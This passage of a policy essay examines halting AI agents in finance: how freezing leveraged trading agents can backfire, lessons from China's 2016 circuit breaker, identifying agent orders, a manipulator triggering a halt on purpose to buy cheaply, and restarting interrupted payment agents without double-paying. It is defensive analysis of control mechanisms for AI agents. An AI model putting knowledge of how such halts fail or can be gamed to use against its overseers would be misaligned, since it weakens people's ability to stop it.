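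Stopping the agent is riskier when it trades with borrowed money, because a frozen agent can't reduce a losing position before the exchange or broker closes it by force. A cap on leverage works better here than a halt, because it prevents the position from becoming so large. Another option is to let a halted agent make only trades that reduce its positions, but if many agents did this in a crash, they would all be selling again.

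Halts can speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before one begins. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed the closures on traders rushing to sell before the halt. However, a short pause in futures trading seems to have helped end the flash crash of 2010, so the design of a halt probably matters a great deal.

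A halt that applies only to AI agents would avoid part of this problem, because other investors could keep trading. But it might also remove buyers, such as the simulated Gemini agents that bought after a fall, although those agents still made the outside crash worse overall. A market-wide halt on agents would also require identifying their orders. The EU standard already expects firms to know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, and a broker that gives agents separate accounts can identify theirs. Neither would identify an agent that a customer lets use an ordinary account through a normal login.

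An adversary might also trigger a halt on purpose. Someone who can push down the price of a thinly traded share could freeze the agents that would otherwise buy it, then buy it cheaply. Requiring a larger fall before the halt starts makes this more expensive, but lets agents sell for longer in a real crash. In Wang and Saxena's tests, a less sensitive halt still worked well when combined with hard limits, but none of their attackers tried to exploit the halt.

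Interrupting payments can cause a different kind of harm. Suppose a company's agent is paying 1,000 salaries and a halt stops it after 600. The other 400 employees may miss rent payments, and if the agent restarts without a reliable record, it may pay the first 600 twice. The Bank of England notes that payment systems need predictable and legally certain results even under stress, whereas AI systems are probabilistic. It also asks who would provide the cash to handle failed, disputed or reversed payments.

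This is a good argument against simply switching off a payment agent, but not against having a way to stop it. The company could keep a payment list that the agent can't edit, give each payment a unique number, and have ordinary software reject any number it has already processed. After a halt, a person or a fixed-rule program could then pay the remaining 400 employees from the same list.
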